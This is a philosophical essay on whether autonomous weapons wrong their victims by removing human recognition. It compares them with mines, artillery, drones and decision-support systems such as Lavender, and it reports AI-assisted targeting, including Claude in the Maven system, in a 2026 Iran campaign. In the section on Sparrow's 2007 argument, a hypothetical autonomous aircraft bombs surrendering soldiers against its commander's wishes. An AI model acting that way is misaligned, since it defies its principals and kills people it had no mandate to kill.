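Sparrow imagines an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. She almost certainly doesn't know who is there, but her staff may have studied the building for weeks and know that it is a barracks, roughly how many soldiers sleep in it, and when. That is a kind of attention to those soldiers, even if nobody knows their names. But the missile takes more than an hour to arrive, and in that time one company may leave and another move in. The officer would not care, as long as the new arrivals were soldiers too. Her attitude is therefore towards whichever enemy soldiers are in the building. If this is enough for recognition,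 it is hard to say why an attitude towards whichever enemy soldiers are in a certain valley would not be.

Defenders can say that she chose the building and the missile will not select among the people inside, whereas an autonomous weapon does select among people. This difference is real, but it seems a strange one for the victim to care about. The soldier in the valley dies because of something about himself, as Nagel required, while the soldier in the barracks dies because he was in the wrong place.

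With a mine, the killer knows even less. An engineer who buries one beside a track does not know who will step on it, and that may not be settled until someone does. If he lays it in front of his own trench during a battle, he can at least expect the victim to be an attacking soldier, but if he leaves it there after the war, the victim may be a child. Most governments have joined the 1997 treaty that bans antipersonnel mines, although Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left it. Campaigners won that ban mainly by pointing to farmers and children who had lost their legs. Hardly anyone complained on behalf of the soldiers, and anti-tank mines, which also kill soldiers whom nobody has chosen, remain legal. If it wronged soldiers to be killed by a device whose victim depends on chance, more people would probably have objected.

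The third case is the strike on a pattern of behaviour. In Pakistan, the CIA carried out "signature strikes", in which it attacked men because they behaved like militants, without knowing their names. Some American officials joked that the agency took any three men doing jumping jacks for a terrorist training camp. Unlike with the missile and the mine, somebody may watch the victims for hours before killing them, but he watches to find out whether they fit a description. If he applies the description mechanically, it is hard to see what the victims would lose if a machine applied it instead.

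A human observer could notice something the description leaves out, for instance that the men with rifles are wedding guests. This is why Asaro wanted a person to interpret the rules in each case. An observer can therefore give people more recognition than a machine with the same checklist would, but this doesn't show that the people who ordered these strikes usually did so.

### Killers who can see

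An attacker can see a man clearly without recognising him as a person. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators, who could see their targets on live video, had deliberately attacked civilians in and around Kherson, and that the attacks were crimes against humanity.

The rules an army sets for its pilots may also affect what they look for. Ukrainian drone units film their strikes and, for each confirmed kill, earn points to spend on equipment, according to *Drones carried out over 80% of all Ukrainian battlefield hits against Russia*. This gives a pilot a good reason to look closely at the man on his screen, namely to prove that he hit him. The pilot may still feel something, but the army has made the death useful to him in a way that has little to do with the man himself, and Nagel would probably find that troubling.

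Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quote an American intelligence source on how special operations staff regarded the people they hunted with armed drones. The source said that to an analyst a person was "just a 'selector'", and that after a while nobody used his real name. The source thought this dehumanised people before anyone had asked whether killing them was legitimate. Sparrow worried that killing people by robot treats them like vermin, but people fighting without robots have long talked about their enemies that way.

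Heller (2023), a professor of international law, builds a general objection on such failings. He argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, is immune to fear and anger, and does what he has decided to do. He says decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists. This is a fair complaint against anyone who argues that humans will make better decisions, but it doesn't refute the relational view. A frightened and prejudiced soldier can still recognise the man he is shooting at. How often soldiers do so is the question, and we can't answer it from Heller's evidence about their errors.

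Hatred also differs from dehumanisation. A soldier who murders a prisoner because he blames him for a friend's death still treats him as someone who can be guilty, rather than as an obstacle or a pest. So war may contain more recognition than the critics allow, though often of a kind nobody would want to preserve.

### Soldiers who could not shoot

The best-known evidence of a better kind comes from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which collects stories from soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to fire. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell was waiting to snipe at fascists when a man ran along the top of the opposing trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, because a man holding up his trousers seemed to him visibly a fellow creature. In the First World War, Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer, crept close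 to an Austrian trench and watched the men drinking coffee. When an officer lit a cigarette, Lussu found he could not shoot him. He could lead a hundred men against another hundred, but picking out one man and killing him seemed quite different. He asked the corporal beside him to shoot, and the corporal would not either.

Firing would have been lawful, as Walzer says, and the men themselves did not think their enemies had stopped being lawful targets. But they saw something about a particular person that made killing him seem wrong or at least repellent, and no description of a combatant would have included it. This is close to what defenders of the relational view mean by recognition, so modern war has at least sometimes contained it.

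But these stories are memorable partly because they are unusual. The shooter was hidden and had time to look, and the enemy was doing something harmless or ridiculous. Orwell had gone out that morning intending to shoot people, and Lussu's remark about leading a hundred men against a hundred suggests that he expected no such difficulty in an ordinary attack. The artillery gunners, who caused most of the wounds in Lussu's war, could seldom see an individual they might choose to spare.

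Walzer's stories also raise a philosophical problem, because in them a soldier recognises a fellow human being and so does not shoot. Nagel's view requires that a soldier can recognise an enemy in this way and still shoot him. Sparrow points out that otherwise the principle would prohibit war rather than guide it. If soldiers cannot kill a man they see as a fellow human being, then those who do kill have presumably failed to see their victims this way, and the relational view would count no killing in war as legitimate.

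A defender can reply that if the same man had been carrying grenades, Orwell might have seen him as a fellow creature and still shot him. That would be recognition too, but it would leave no trace in a memoir, because from outside the shot would look like any other. This seems plausible, but it also means that nobody can say how common recognition is.

Another of Walzer's stories, from Robert Graves, fits the relational view less well, because Graves recognised the German he saw but this did not protect the man. Graves was sniping when he saw him taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who was a better shot and killed the German.

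Heller argues in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that sparing people whom one may lawfully kill is more likely to dehumanise war than to make it more humane, because of its unintended consequences. A man a sniper spares today may kill someone tomorrow. But Orwell and Lussu were not trying to reduce deaths, and few people think worse of them for failing to.

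### Watching the same man for days

Crews of remotely piloted aircraft such as the Reaper have had more time to look than Orwell did. A crew may follow one man for days, watch him eat and see him with his children, and then receive an order to kill him. Renic and Schwarz, who are very critical of the American drone programme, acknowledge in a note that many accounts describe these strikes as intimate and psychologically hard on the crews. They think dehumanisation in the programme happened mainly among policymakers and less among those who carried out the strikes.

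This would explain why accounts of the programme seem to contradict each other. An analyst who tracks a phone sees a number, while a pilot sees a man walking across a yard. The pilot is more likely to recognise him as a person, but someone else has probably already decided to kill him.

Psychologists have tried to measure how killing at a distance affects crews. In a 2014 survey of 1,084 American drone operators, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found that 4.3 per cent reported symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder, although they were in no physical danger. The researchers compared this with rates of 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment.

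Such figures are weak evidence about recognition. An operator may be distressed by long shifts, or by seeing his own side's soldiers die on the screen while he can do nothing. He may also recognise a man fully, decide that the man has to be killed, and sleep well afterwards. But the studies do undermine the assumption that distance makes killing feel like a video game. Claude Eatherly, an American pilot with a fairly small part in the bombing of Hiroshima, suffered immense guilt over people he had never seen, though remorse like his comes too late to help the dead. Renic and Schwarz begin their article with the letters between Eatherly and the philosopher Günther Anders.

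### Surrendering to a drone

A surrender is clearer evidence than a survey because what the operator recognises changes what he does. In 2023, Ukrainian drone pilots pitied Ruslan Anitin and guided him to their lines. Ukraine had already published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone, and other soldiers have done so since. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade claimed that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its remotely controlled ground robots and drones with no infantry present.

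A soldier who raises his hands under shellfire may be five kilometres from anyone who could accept his surrender, and the gunner will probably never know. A remotely piloted drone lets the killer be even further from the battlefield, but the soldier at least has a chance to surrender, because the operator could notice him through its camera.

We don't know how likely a surrendering soldier is to be spared. Armies publish films of surrenders that went well and seldom publish the others, so we can't tell from the known cases how many soldiers raised their hands and died anyway. Nor do these cases show that only a human could have accepted the surrenders. A machine could be programmed to respond to a published signal whether or not the soldier seemed sincere, whereas Anitin's pursuers had to be persuaded that he was. But the pilots did more than detect raised hands. They had to decide what to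 do about a man who might have been tricking them, and they gave him the benefit of the doubt partly because they felt sorry for him.

### What Nagel asks of the killer

Defenders of the relational view can answer part of the objection by saying that the killer owes the victim recognition even if the victim never experiences it. It would then not matter that soldiers under bombardment never see the gunners.

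Nagel's wording only partly supports this, because he also says that the attacker must act toward his target "with the intention that he receive it as a subject". A gunner who hopes to catch a platoon asleep does not have that intention, however seriously he thinks about them before he fires.

So the reply depends on the more charitable reading of Nagel, which requires only that the victim could recognise the attack if he knew the facts. Even on that reading, it answers only half the objection. The gunner cannot see the platoon, so if recognition is his duty, the defender has to explain how the gunner performs it. The defender would probably answer that the gunner can think about people he cannot see, but so can an officer choosing where to send an autonomous weapon.

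### A norm that people break

Another reply is that a norm can remain valid even if people often violate it. Lying is still usually wrong, for example, even though people lie every day. Nagel never claimed that armies recognise their enemies as they should. He thought the conventions then in force were a far from perfect expression of the moral basis of the rules of war, and in much of his essay he criticised the way his own country was fighting.

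This is a good answer to stories about soldiers who hate or dehumanise the people they kill. When soldiers murder prisoners, other soldiers sometimes report them, courts try them, and their own governments are ashamed or at least pretend to be. These reactions show that there is a norm against killing prisoners even though some soldiers break it, so the murders don't prove that soldiers owe prisoners nothing.

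The idea that soldiers accept a norm of recognition but often break it works less well for artillery. If gunners were breaking a norm whenever they shelled a trench without considering the men in it, we would expect somebody to blame them. Military courts don't, and neither do most veterans or philosophers. People criticise gunners for shelling civilians or using more shells than the target requires, but not for thinking about something else while they load. This suggests that soldiers and the public have never accepted a norm that requires recognition of each enemy soldier.

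Defenders of the relational view usually present it as an explanation of rules that armies already have. Sparrow, for instance, draws it from the rule of distinction. If the view condemns a practice that those rules have always allowed, it no longer explains them and is instead a proposal to reform them. A philosopher can still argue for such a reform, as the first abolitionists argued for a norm that hardly anyone accepted.

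### Condemning older weapons too

Some defenders are willing to accept that. Sparrow admits that comparing autonomous weapons with cruise missiles and mines may make people more uncomfortable about the familiar weapons instead of reassuring them about the new ones. Jenkins and Purves pressed the comparison on the assumption that their readers would rather keep the missiles, but rejecting the missiles too would not be absurd. Nagel condemned the bombing and strafing of villages where guerrillas might be hiding, which the American government defended at the time as a regrettable necessity.

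The difficulty for the relational view is how much of modern warfare it would rule out. Giving up antipersonnel mines puts an army at some disadvantage, but many armies have done it, and giving up signature strikes would be a smaller loss. If the view also condemned unobserved artillery, long-range missiles and most bombing, hardly any state could defend itself without wronging its attackers, and the view would be close to pacifism. Sparrow can't welcome this result as a pacifist might, because he wants a principle that sometimes permits soldiers to kill.

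A defender therefore has to draw a line between the mine and the rifle, and needs a reason for it other than that it excludes autonomous weapons. The line could depend on whether anyone considered the people where the weapon would strike. This test would allow a missile aimed at a barracks that somebody has studied and an artillery barrage with a competent observer. It would forbid most mines and the shelling of woods on the chance that someone is in them. It would also allow some autonomous weapons, such as one that an officer sends into an area after satisfying herself that only enemy soldiers remain there.

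### Physical and psychological absence

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns describes increasing depersonalisation in the use of weapons. Traditionally, the person who fired a weapon decided whom to attack and was present with the weapon. The operator of an armed drone is physically absent. The user of an autonomous weapon can be "psychologically" absent as well, because she does not decide on the spot to fire, and the weapon fires some time after she activates it.

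If recognition matters, there may be even more reason to preserve it in a practice that contains only a little. Critics argue that if artillery contains little recognition, not much can be lost by removing the rest. But two brothers who speak once a year still have a reason not to stop altogether. This reply answers the objection better than the appeal to a broken norm does.

However, weapons have not become steadily more depersonalised. A gunner stands next to his gun but is absent from the place where his shells land. The engineer who lays a mine is absent in both of Heyns's senses when it explodes, perhaps ten years later. A Ukrainian drone pilot may be kilometres away but still see his victim's expression. If we rank weapons by how much the killer knows about the person he kills, a remotely piloted drone is closer to a rifle than a howitzer is, and a landmine may be more depersonalised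 than an autonomous weapon.

Whether autonomous weapons are a further step away from recognition therefore depends on what they replace. If an army replaces drone pilots with machines that choose their own targets, it removes a person who was looking at the victim. If it uses the same machines instead of shelling a wood at random, very little recognition is lost, and the officer who sends them may have thought harder about who was in the wood than one who orders the shelling. Heyns's argument supports keeping the pilots but gives much less reason to prefer shelling to autonomous weapons.

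### Systematic killing

Renic and Schwarz try to explain what is wrong with the move to autonomous weapons by comparing it with earlier methodical killing. They don't claim that soldiers usually behave well, and they accept that rage and fear have caused countless atrocities. But they argue that people who praise machines for having no passions overlook the atrocities that were committed calmly, which include some of the worst in history.

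Renic and Schwarz call the danger "intensified systematization", meaning violence in which people mainly calculate, classify and look for the most efficient way to eliminate others. In the Boer War, British forces swept the country in drives organised like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the body count, which gave units a reason to kill anyone who might be an enemy and to count the dead as enemies. Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps, but insist that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide. They think such systems degrade victims by reducing them to members of a category, so that nothing an individual is or does can get him out of it.

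The systems also degrade the killers. Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. A superior's approval lets them stop treating the killing as their own choice. Routine lets them concentrate on the details of the task, so they have fewer occasions for doubt. Contempt for the victims then weakens any remaining resistance. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons reproduce all three effects. Operators rarely understand the machine's calculations well enough to challenge them, so its apparent superiority takes the place of a superior's approval. Its speed removes the occasions for doubt, and its software handles people as patterns of data.

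*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) builds on this argument and connects it with moral deskilling, the fear that people who hand their moral judgements to machines lose the ability to make them. If that is right, even rare acts of recognition may matter, because soldiers who never have to look at an enemy would eventually forget how to spare one.

The history is persuasive about the danger of categories but less so about the danger of autonomy. Humans carried out all of these killings, and even the American drone programme, Renic and Schwarz's most recent example, depended on human pilots. Renic and Schwarz accept this and describe autonomous weapons as accelerating an old problem. But an army could reduce that problem a good deal by abolishing body counts and setting stricter standards for targets, whoever or whatever does the shooting. The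 Boer War drives and the body count were also so terrible mainly because their categories included civilians. A torpedo that attacks one class of warship uses a category too, and it is hard to see it as a continuation of those drives. Renic and Schwarz partly allow for this when they say their objection applies especially to counterterrorism and urban fighting, where a weapon has to do more than recognise a uniform.

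Heller goes further and says that the laws of war themselves rely on a "machine logic". They sort people into combatants and civilians, or into fighting and surrendered, usually by what is visible. A uniformed soldier is a lawful target even if he does not intend to fight, and a man who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or shows a white flag. Heller thinks this is a virtue, because tired and frightened soldiers can follow simple rules. If he is right, soldiers have been classifying people all along with the law's approval. But the law only defines whom a soldier may kill. He is still free to look again at a man in the permitted category and let him go, as Orwell did.

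Heller also points to reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot into a place where the enemy may be hiding without knowing who is there, and to the CAPTOR, a naval mine that releases a homing torpedo when it detects a submarine. In both cases, he argues, soldiers decide to attack whatever meets certain conditions, much as they would with an autonomous weapon. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply that knowing a target's characteristics is not the same as understanding what it is to kill a human being. A soldier who fires into a wood may know nothing about the people there, but he understands what it means to hit one of them, which a machine could fail to understand even if it identified them all.

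This is the best reply to the history of unseen killing, because it separates recognising a person from knowing who he is. It also explains why the strikes based on patterns of behaviour are disturbing even though somebody watched the victims. But the officer who launches an autonomous weapon understands what killing is just as well as the soldier firing into the wood. Schwarz and Renic answer that programming a system whose exact actions nobody can predict is not the same as deciding to kill in the moment, and they doubt that it involves human judgement "in sufficient quantities". They may be right, but that makes the difference a matter of when people exercise judgement and how much, and the engineer who laid the CAPTOR does badly by that measure too. They reply that the CAPTOR has much less autonomy than the systems that worry critics, which is true but does not bring the engineer any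 closer to the submarine's crew.

In his 2025 reply, Heller complains that Schwarz and Renic have made their position impossible to refute. He would change his mind if machines turned out to obey the laws of war less well than soldiers, but he thinks nothing could change theirs. His complaint is only partly fair, because although casualty figures could not refute the claim that a machine cannot understand death, Renic and Schwarz also predict that systematic killing weakens restraint and leads to more abuse. That prediction could turn out to be false. The evidence for it is indirect, since all their examples are of people killing people.

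### Which versions survive

The record of modern war does not refute the view that legitimate killing requires the killer to consider each person he kills, but it makes that view much harder to accept. Anyone who holds it must say that most of the soldiers who died under shellfire in 1916 suffered a wrong that almost nobody noticed, not even the other soldiers in their trench.

Asaro's requirement of a considered human decision for each attack would rule out much less of modern war. Armies have often met it by using artillery observers and staff who study a building before a missile strike. He would have to reject mines and the habit of firing into woods, which he might do gladly. The bigger problem is that his view still cannot exclude every autonomous weapon.

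The history of modern war poses the least difficulty for accounts that require only an ability in the killer. Skerker and colleagues require that whoever has permission to kill be able to understand what a life is worth, and Leveringhaus requires that somebody be able to hold fire. The gunner thinking about his lunch has both abilities, whether or not he uses them. But if an unused ability is enough, it is hard to say what the dead man was owed. Suppose a gunner kills one man without a thought, and a machine kills another just as quickly. The first man gained nothing from the gunner's unused ability, and it is hard to argue that he was treated with more respect. This is a problem for Skerker and colleagues, who claim that the machine wrongs its victim, but not for Leveringhaus, who makes no such claim.

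The comparison with missiles and shells is most damaging to Sparrow's claim that autonomous weapons remove the personal relationship between killer and target. As he partly concedes, if that relationship exists in a missile strike, it also exists in the launch of an autonomous weapon. His other claim, that sending a robot expresses contempt, withstands the comparison fairly easily. Conventions about respect do not have to be consistent, so people may regard shells as an ordinary hazard of war and robots as an insult. But this second claim still has all the weaknesses of relying on public opinion.

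The more modest view, that recognition is valuable and armies should keep it where they can, holds up best. It doesn't imply that every autonomous weapon wrongs its victims, and it allows enough saved lives to outweigh the loss of recognition. But it does imply that an army should prefer a piloted drone to a howitzer when either would do, and should be slow to replace the pilot. In Ukraine the pilots' work is already changing. Heller cites a 2024 New York Times report on drones that a human no longer has to steer once they have locked onto a target. A pilot who picks out a man and watches him before the drone locks on has probably recognised him as much as any rifleman would, even though software flies the last stretch.

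## What counts as a human decision to kill

A drone pilot who picks out a man, watches him and lets software steer for the last stretch has clearly decided to kill him. In most attacks it is harder to say who decided, because one officer sets the aim, another compiles the targets and a third gives the order. Software may also do some of the work at each stage.

Defenders of the relational view have to say what the human must do. Taken together, Nagel, Asaro, Leveringhaus and Sparrow want somebody to direct the attack at the people it kills, judge what makes them targets, be able to refrain from attacking, and answer for their deaths. One person may meet all these conditions, several people may share them, or some may not be met.

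### A sniper and a map square

A sniper who shoots an enemy officer does all four things. But even he seldom relies only on what he can see. His spotter may have told him that the man in the doorway is directing mortar fire, and he may be unable to check. He can still ask how the spotter knows, and hold his fire if the answer is poor. Judging that someone is a target must be compatible with taking another person's word for it, because otherwise hardly any soldier would ever make that judgment.

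Suppose an artillery officer orders fire on a map square where an observer has just seen a company of infantry digging in. She can't tell the soldiers apart, but she is attacking that company because of what it is doing. She can cancel the order until the guns fire, and she will have to answer for it. The next day she shells another square because it contains a wood where soldiers might hide. She has the same control over this order and the same responsibility for it, but she has judged only the wood.

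The two orders may look the same on paper, so the fact that a human gave an order is little evidence that anyone considered the people it killed.

### A weapon released for a day

Suppose a commander releases an aircraft to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square over the next day, and nobody can guide it or call it back. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that a weapon like this can still be under meaningful human control, because the commander can exercise it before launch.

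She can start by choosing the hardware, since an aircraft with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Then she chooses the place and time. Wood imagines a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations, but may mistake a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle for a tank. She can keep it away from building sites and send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be in their fields. She also sets the targeting parameters, such as requiring several sensors to agree before the weapon fires, or loading a list of markings it must not attack. Each choice limits what the weapon can do. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine applies them. He thinks it is enough for humans to be in the policy loop.

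Wood says that if the weapon destroys a bulldozer anyway, the commander was still in control of it. He compares her to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building the enemy is firing from. The soldier knows a civilian might be inside, and he can't control where the fragments go, but nobody would say he has no control over his grenade.

Wood argues against groups such as Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, which have demanded human control over individual attacks. He calls this demand a ban in disguise, because a weapon that works without supervision could never meet it. He points out that it would also forbid some defences against incoming missiles. This is a problem for a general rule about weapons, but not for the relational view, which gives no reason to object to shooting down a missile with nobody in it.

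Wood makes a good case that the commander controls the weapon, but one of his own examples suggests that she could do so and still give no thought to the people it kills. He imagines that a smart thermostat keeps his office comfortable for him, and that he forgets about a visiting colleague who may fall ill if the room is cold. Wood says he controls the thermostat throughout but has failed in a duty to his colleague. Similarly, a commander could fully control her weapon and still fail in a duty to the crews of the vehicles it attacks, if she has such a duty.

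Wood would say that she directs the attack at these crews, because she wanted every armoured vehicle in the square destroyed and the weapon destroys each one as a result. This is more persuasive than it would be if the aircraft carried one missile and she told it to hit any armoured vehicle it found. She would then have decided that some crew would die and left the machine to select which. No human could tell the dead men's families why that crew was hit and not the one behind it. But a rifleman who fires at the first of ten advancing soldiers to come into view may not have a much better answer.

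A bigger difficulty is that she can't hold back once the weapon is in the air, even if a crew abandons its vehicle at noon or the two sides agree on a ceasefire at three. A gunner also loses the ability to hold back, but only for the half-minute that the shell is in flight. How much the delay matters depends on how fast the facts change. A commander's judgement about a patch of empty ocean may still be sound a day later, while a judgement about a city street may be out of date in ten minutes. Wood says that precautions have to become more extensive as the time between release and impact grows, and that responsible use needs narrow limits of time and place. He also excludes weapons that keep learning after release, and assumes that users act in good faith.

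### Sparrow's 2007 argument about responsibility

Wood concludes that when people use autonomous weapons properly, everything the weapons bring about is still those people's doing. Nearly twenty years earlier, Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that once machines became autonomous enough, nobody could fairly be held responsible for what they did.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It understood the situation and acted for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or even because it wanted revenge for other robots. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when the machine does it.

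Sparrow's first premise is that, in any war, an army may use a weapon only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks this is the least respect we owe our enemies. Their relatives are also entitled to know who killed them and why, and nobody can enforce the rules of war without identifying who broke them. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

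Sparrow then considers who could be blamed, starting with the programmers. They may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, in which case the army took on the risk. If the machine learns from experience, it may also do things that its programmers could not predict or control. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, as they would if her artillery shells landed off target. Sparrow agrees as long as the weapon is merely unpredictable. But manufacturers advertise it as choosing its own targets, and her orders influence its choices without determining them. He argues that the more the weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to blame her for its choices.

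The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow says that to hold someone responsible we must be able to imagine punishing them, and that punishment requires someone who can suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would count as punishment only if the robot's suffering moved us as a person's does, so that we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a person, and armies would have to worry about its death as they do about a soldier's, even though they built robots partly to avoid such deaths.

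Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons, because nobody is left to hold responsible. He compares them to child soldiers, who make their own choices and so are not fully under their commanders' control, but are too young to be blamed for what they do. An army could still blame the commander of an autonomous weapon. Enemy soldiers would then have someone to hold responsible, but the army would be treating its officer unjustly.

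This is a responsibility gap, like the one in Horowitz's example of the robot soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats Sparrow's version of the objection as the most fully developed and challenges its step about punishment. But even a sensible way to punish a robot would do little to satisfy the relational view, which requires a human being to answer for the killing.

The more common reply is that the commander is responsible because she released the weapon. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a street can't excuse himself by saying that the tiger chose its victims. If the commander knew that her weapon sometimes attacked people who were surrendering, she knowingly risked their lives and can fairly be held responsible. If years of testing gave her strong reason to think it never would, she is probably no more to blame than a gunner whose shell had a hidden flaw.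 Sparrow's own premise allows for such accidents as long as they are rare.

This reply works for most weapons that anyone is likely to build soon, but it doesn't remove the gap entirely. At worst, the commander was reckless, whereas someone who bombs surrendering soldiers on purpose is a murderer. If the machine is enough of an agent to commit murder, nobody answers for the murder itself. If it is only a tool, there was no murder, just as there is none when a tiger kills a man. The comparison with child soldiers doesn't settle which description is right, because people blame their commanders very severely, but largely for what they did to the children.

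The argument also applies mainly to cases where the machine does something its commander did not want. If it kills the enemy soldier in the desert whom she sent it to kill, she can fairly be held responsible for his death. Sparrow himself wrote in 2007 that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. He expected armies to drop the requirement eventually, because a weapon that had to wait for approval would lose to one that did not.

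### Approving what software proposes

Sparrow also saw that human approval might not be enough. Engineers were then working on displays that would interpret a fighter aircraft's radar and show the pilot other aircraft as icons marked friend or foe. A pilot who fires at an enemy icon makes the final decision, but he depends completely on the software's classification. Sparrow asked whether we could still hold him responsible if the icon was wrong.

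Decision-support systems now do something similar with people and buildings on the ground. Pfaff wrote in The Strategy Bridge that humans who act on the output of such systems still respect the people affected, since a human makes the decision. Wood thinks the opposite is often true, and that people who simply defer to these systems become "meat-robots pressing buttons". He calls a weapon "will-extending" if it carries out what its user has already decided, and a system "will-offloading" if it leads its user to stop deciding. He regards decision-support systems as the typical example of will-offloading.

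The best-known account of such deference comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days. The officers said they often checked little more than whether the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

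The Israeli military denied this, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify or predict who was a terrorist, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't tell how carefully the analysts worked. But the military defended itself largely by insisting that humans judge each target, which suggests it accepted that they should.

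Experiments show how easily people defer to a machine. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran a simulation in which participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians, using images that left them uncertain, and decide whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, which made them much less accurate. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

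None of the participants were experienced targeting officers, and no lives were at stake. A trained officer might defer to the machine less, or might defer to it more after seeing it succeed many times. The second study suggests that a short course on AI might make some officers trust it more.

A quick approval can still be a real decision. A surgeon may glance at a laboratory report for ten seconds before she operates, and we still say that she decided to operate. She knows what would make the report suspicious, she has examined the patient herself, and she can order another test. Similarly, an officer who approves a target in twenty seconds may have spent the morning studying the same street. Whether his approval is a real decision depends on whether he has anything to compare the proposal with and whether he would reject it if something looked wrong. If he has only the software's summary,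 he can refuse a target, but he has no reason to refuse one rather than another.

The same problem has come up in ordinary life under European law. As Pfaff mentions, people have a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Regulators then had to explain that a company can't get around this right by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces.

If Wood is right, the usual way of judging what counts as a human decision to kill is badly misleading. A commander who spends a day working out where and when to release an autonomous weapon may have thought more about the people it will kill than an officer who uses software and approves fifty names in 15 minutes. Yet the December 2025 treaty draft would cover her weapon and probably not his software, because an operator intervenes before each of his strikes.

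But Wood's comparison is not quite fair, because it sets a commander who acts in good faith and knows her weapon well against an operator who has stopped thinking. A commander could be lazy and use the same targeting parameters every day without looking at the map, while a careful operator could reject half of what the software proposes. Wood accepts that, with good design and training, a decision-support system can help its user to judge. The operator can also look at the target as it is now and refuse to attack, a chance the commander gives up. His army may give him too little time to do this, which is a reason to give him more.

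### A campaign planned by software

Sparrow returns to the subject in *Robots and Respect Revisited*, an essay whose subtitle describes a move from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations. Using software to plan a whole campaign raises a separate problem, because humans could fire every weapon without anyone having worked out why these targets, and not others, were on the list.

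The American campaign against Iran in 2026 came closer to this than any earlier war. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, classifies targets and recommends weapons. It used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

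A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though each may have received more human attention than that, since many people work on targets at once and the United States had prepared much of its list years before. The legal justifications are more worrying from Asaro's point of view, because he wanted a person to work out whether the rules permit an attack. An officer who receives a finished argument that an attack is permitted can still disagree with it, but he starts from a conclusion that no person reached.

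On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian and United Nations officials say it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under twelve. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the American target database still listed the site as military.

Accounts of why the school was hit differ mainly in how much they blame haste and software. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who blame the people who compile target lists from intelligence and satellite photographs. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database,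 so the commanders never saw the note. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry to Bloomberg also mentioned compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Nobody has produced evidence that software decided on its own to attack the school.

So humans probably made every formal decision that led to the strike. Someone had once judged the site to be military, others reviewed it several times, and a commander approved the attack. The one person known to have noticed what the site had become seems to have had no part in the decision.

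Defenders of the relational view can accept that several people may share a decision. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes agency in modern targeting as distributed over many places and connected systems, but this need not mean that nobody decides. Nine judges can decide a case together, but if only one had read the file and the other eight voted without speaking to her, it would be odd to say the court had considered the defendant. At Minab, an attack went ahead even though the person who had looked and the people who decided never shared what they knew with each other.

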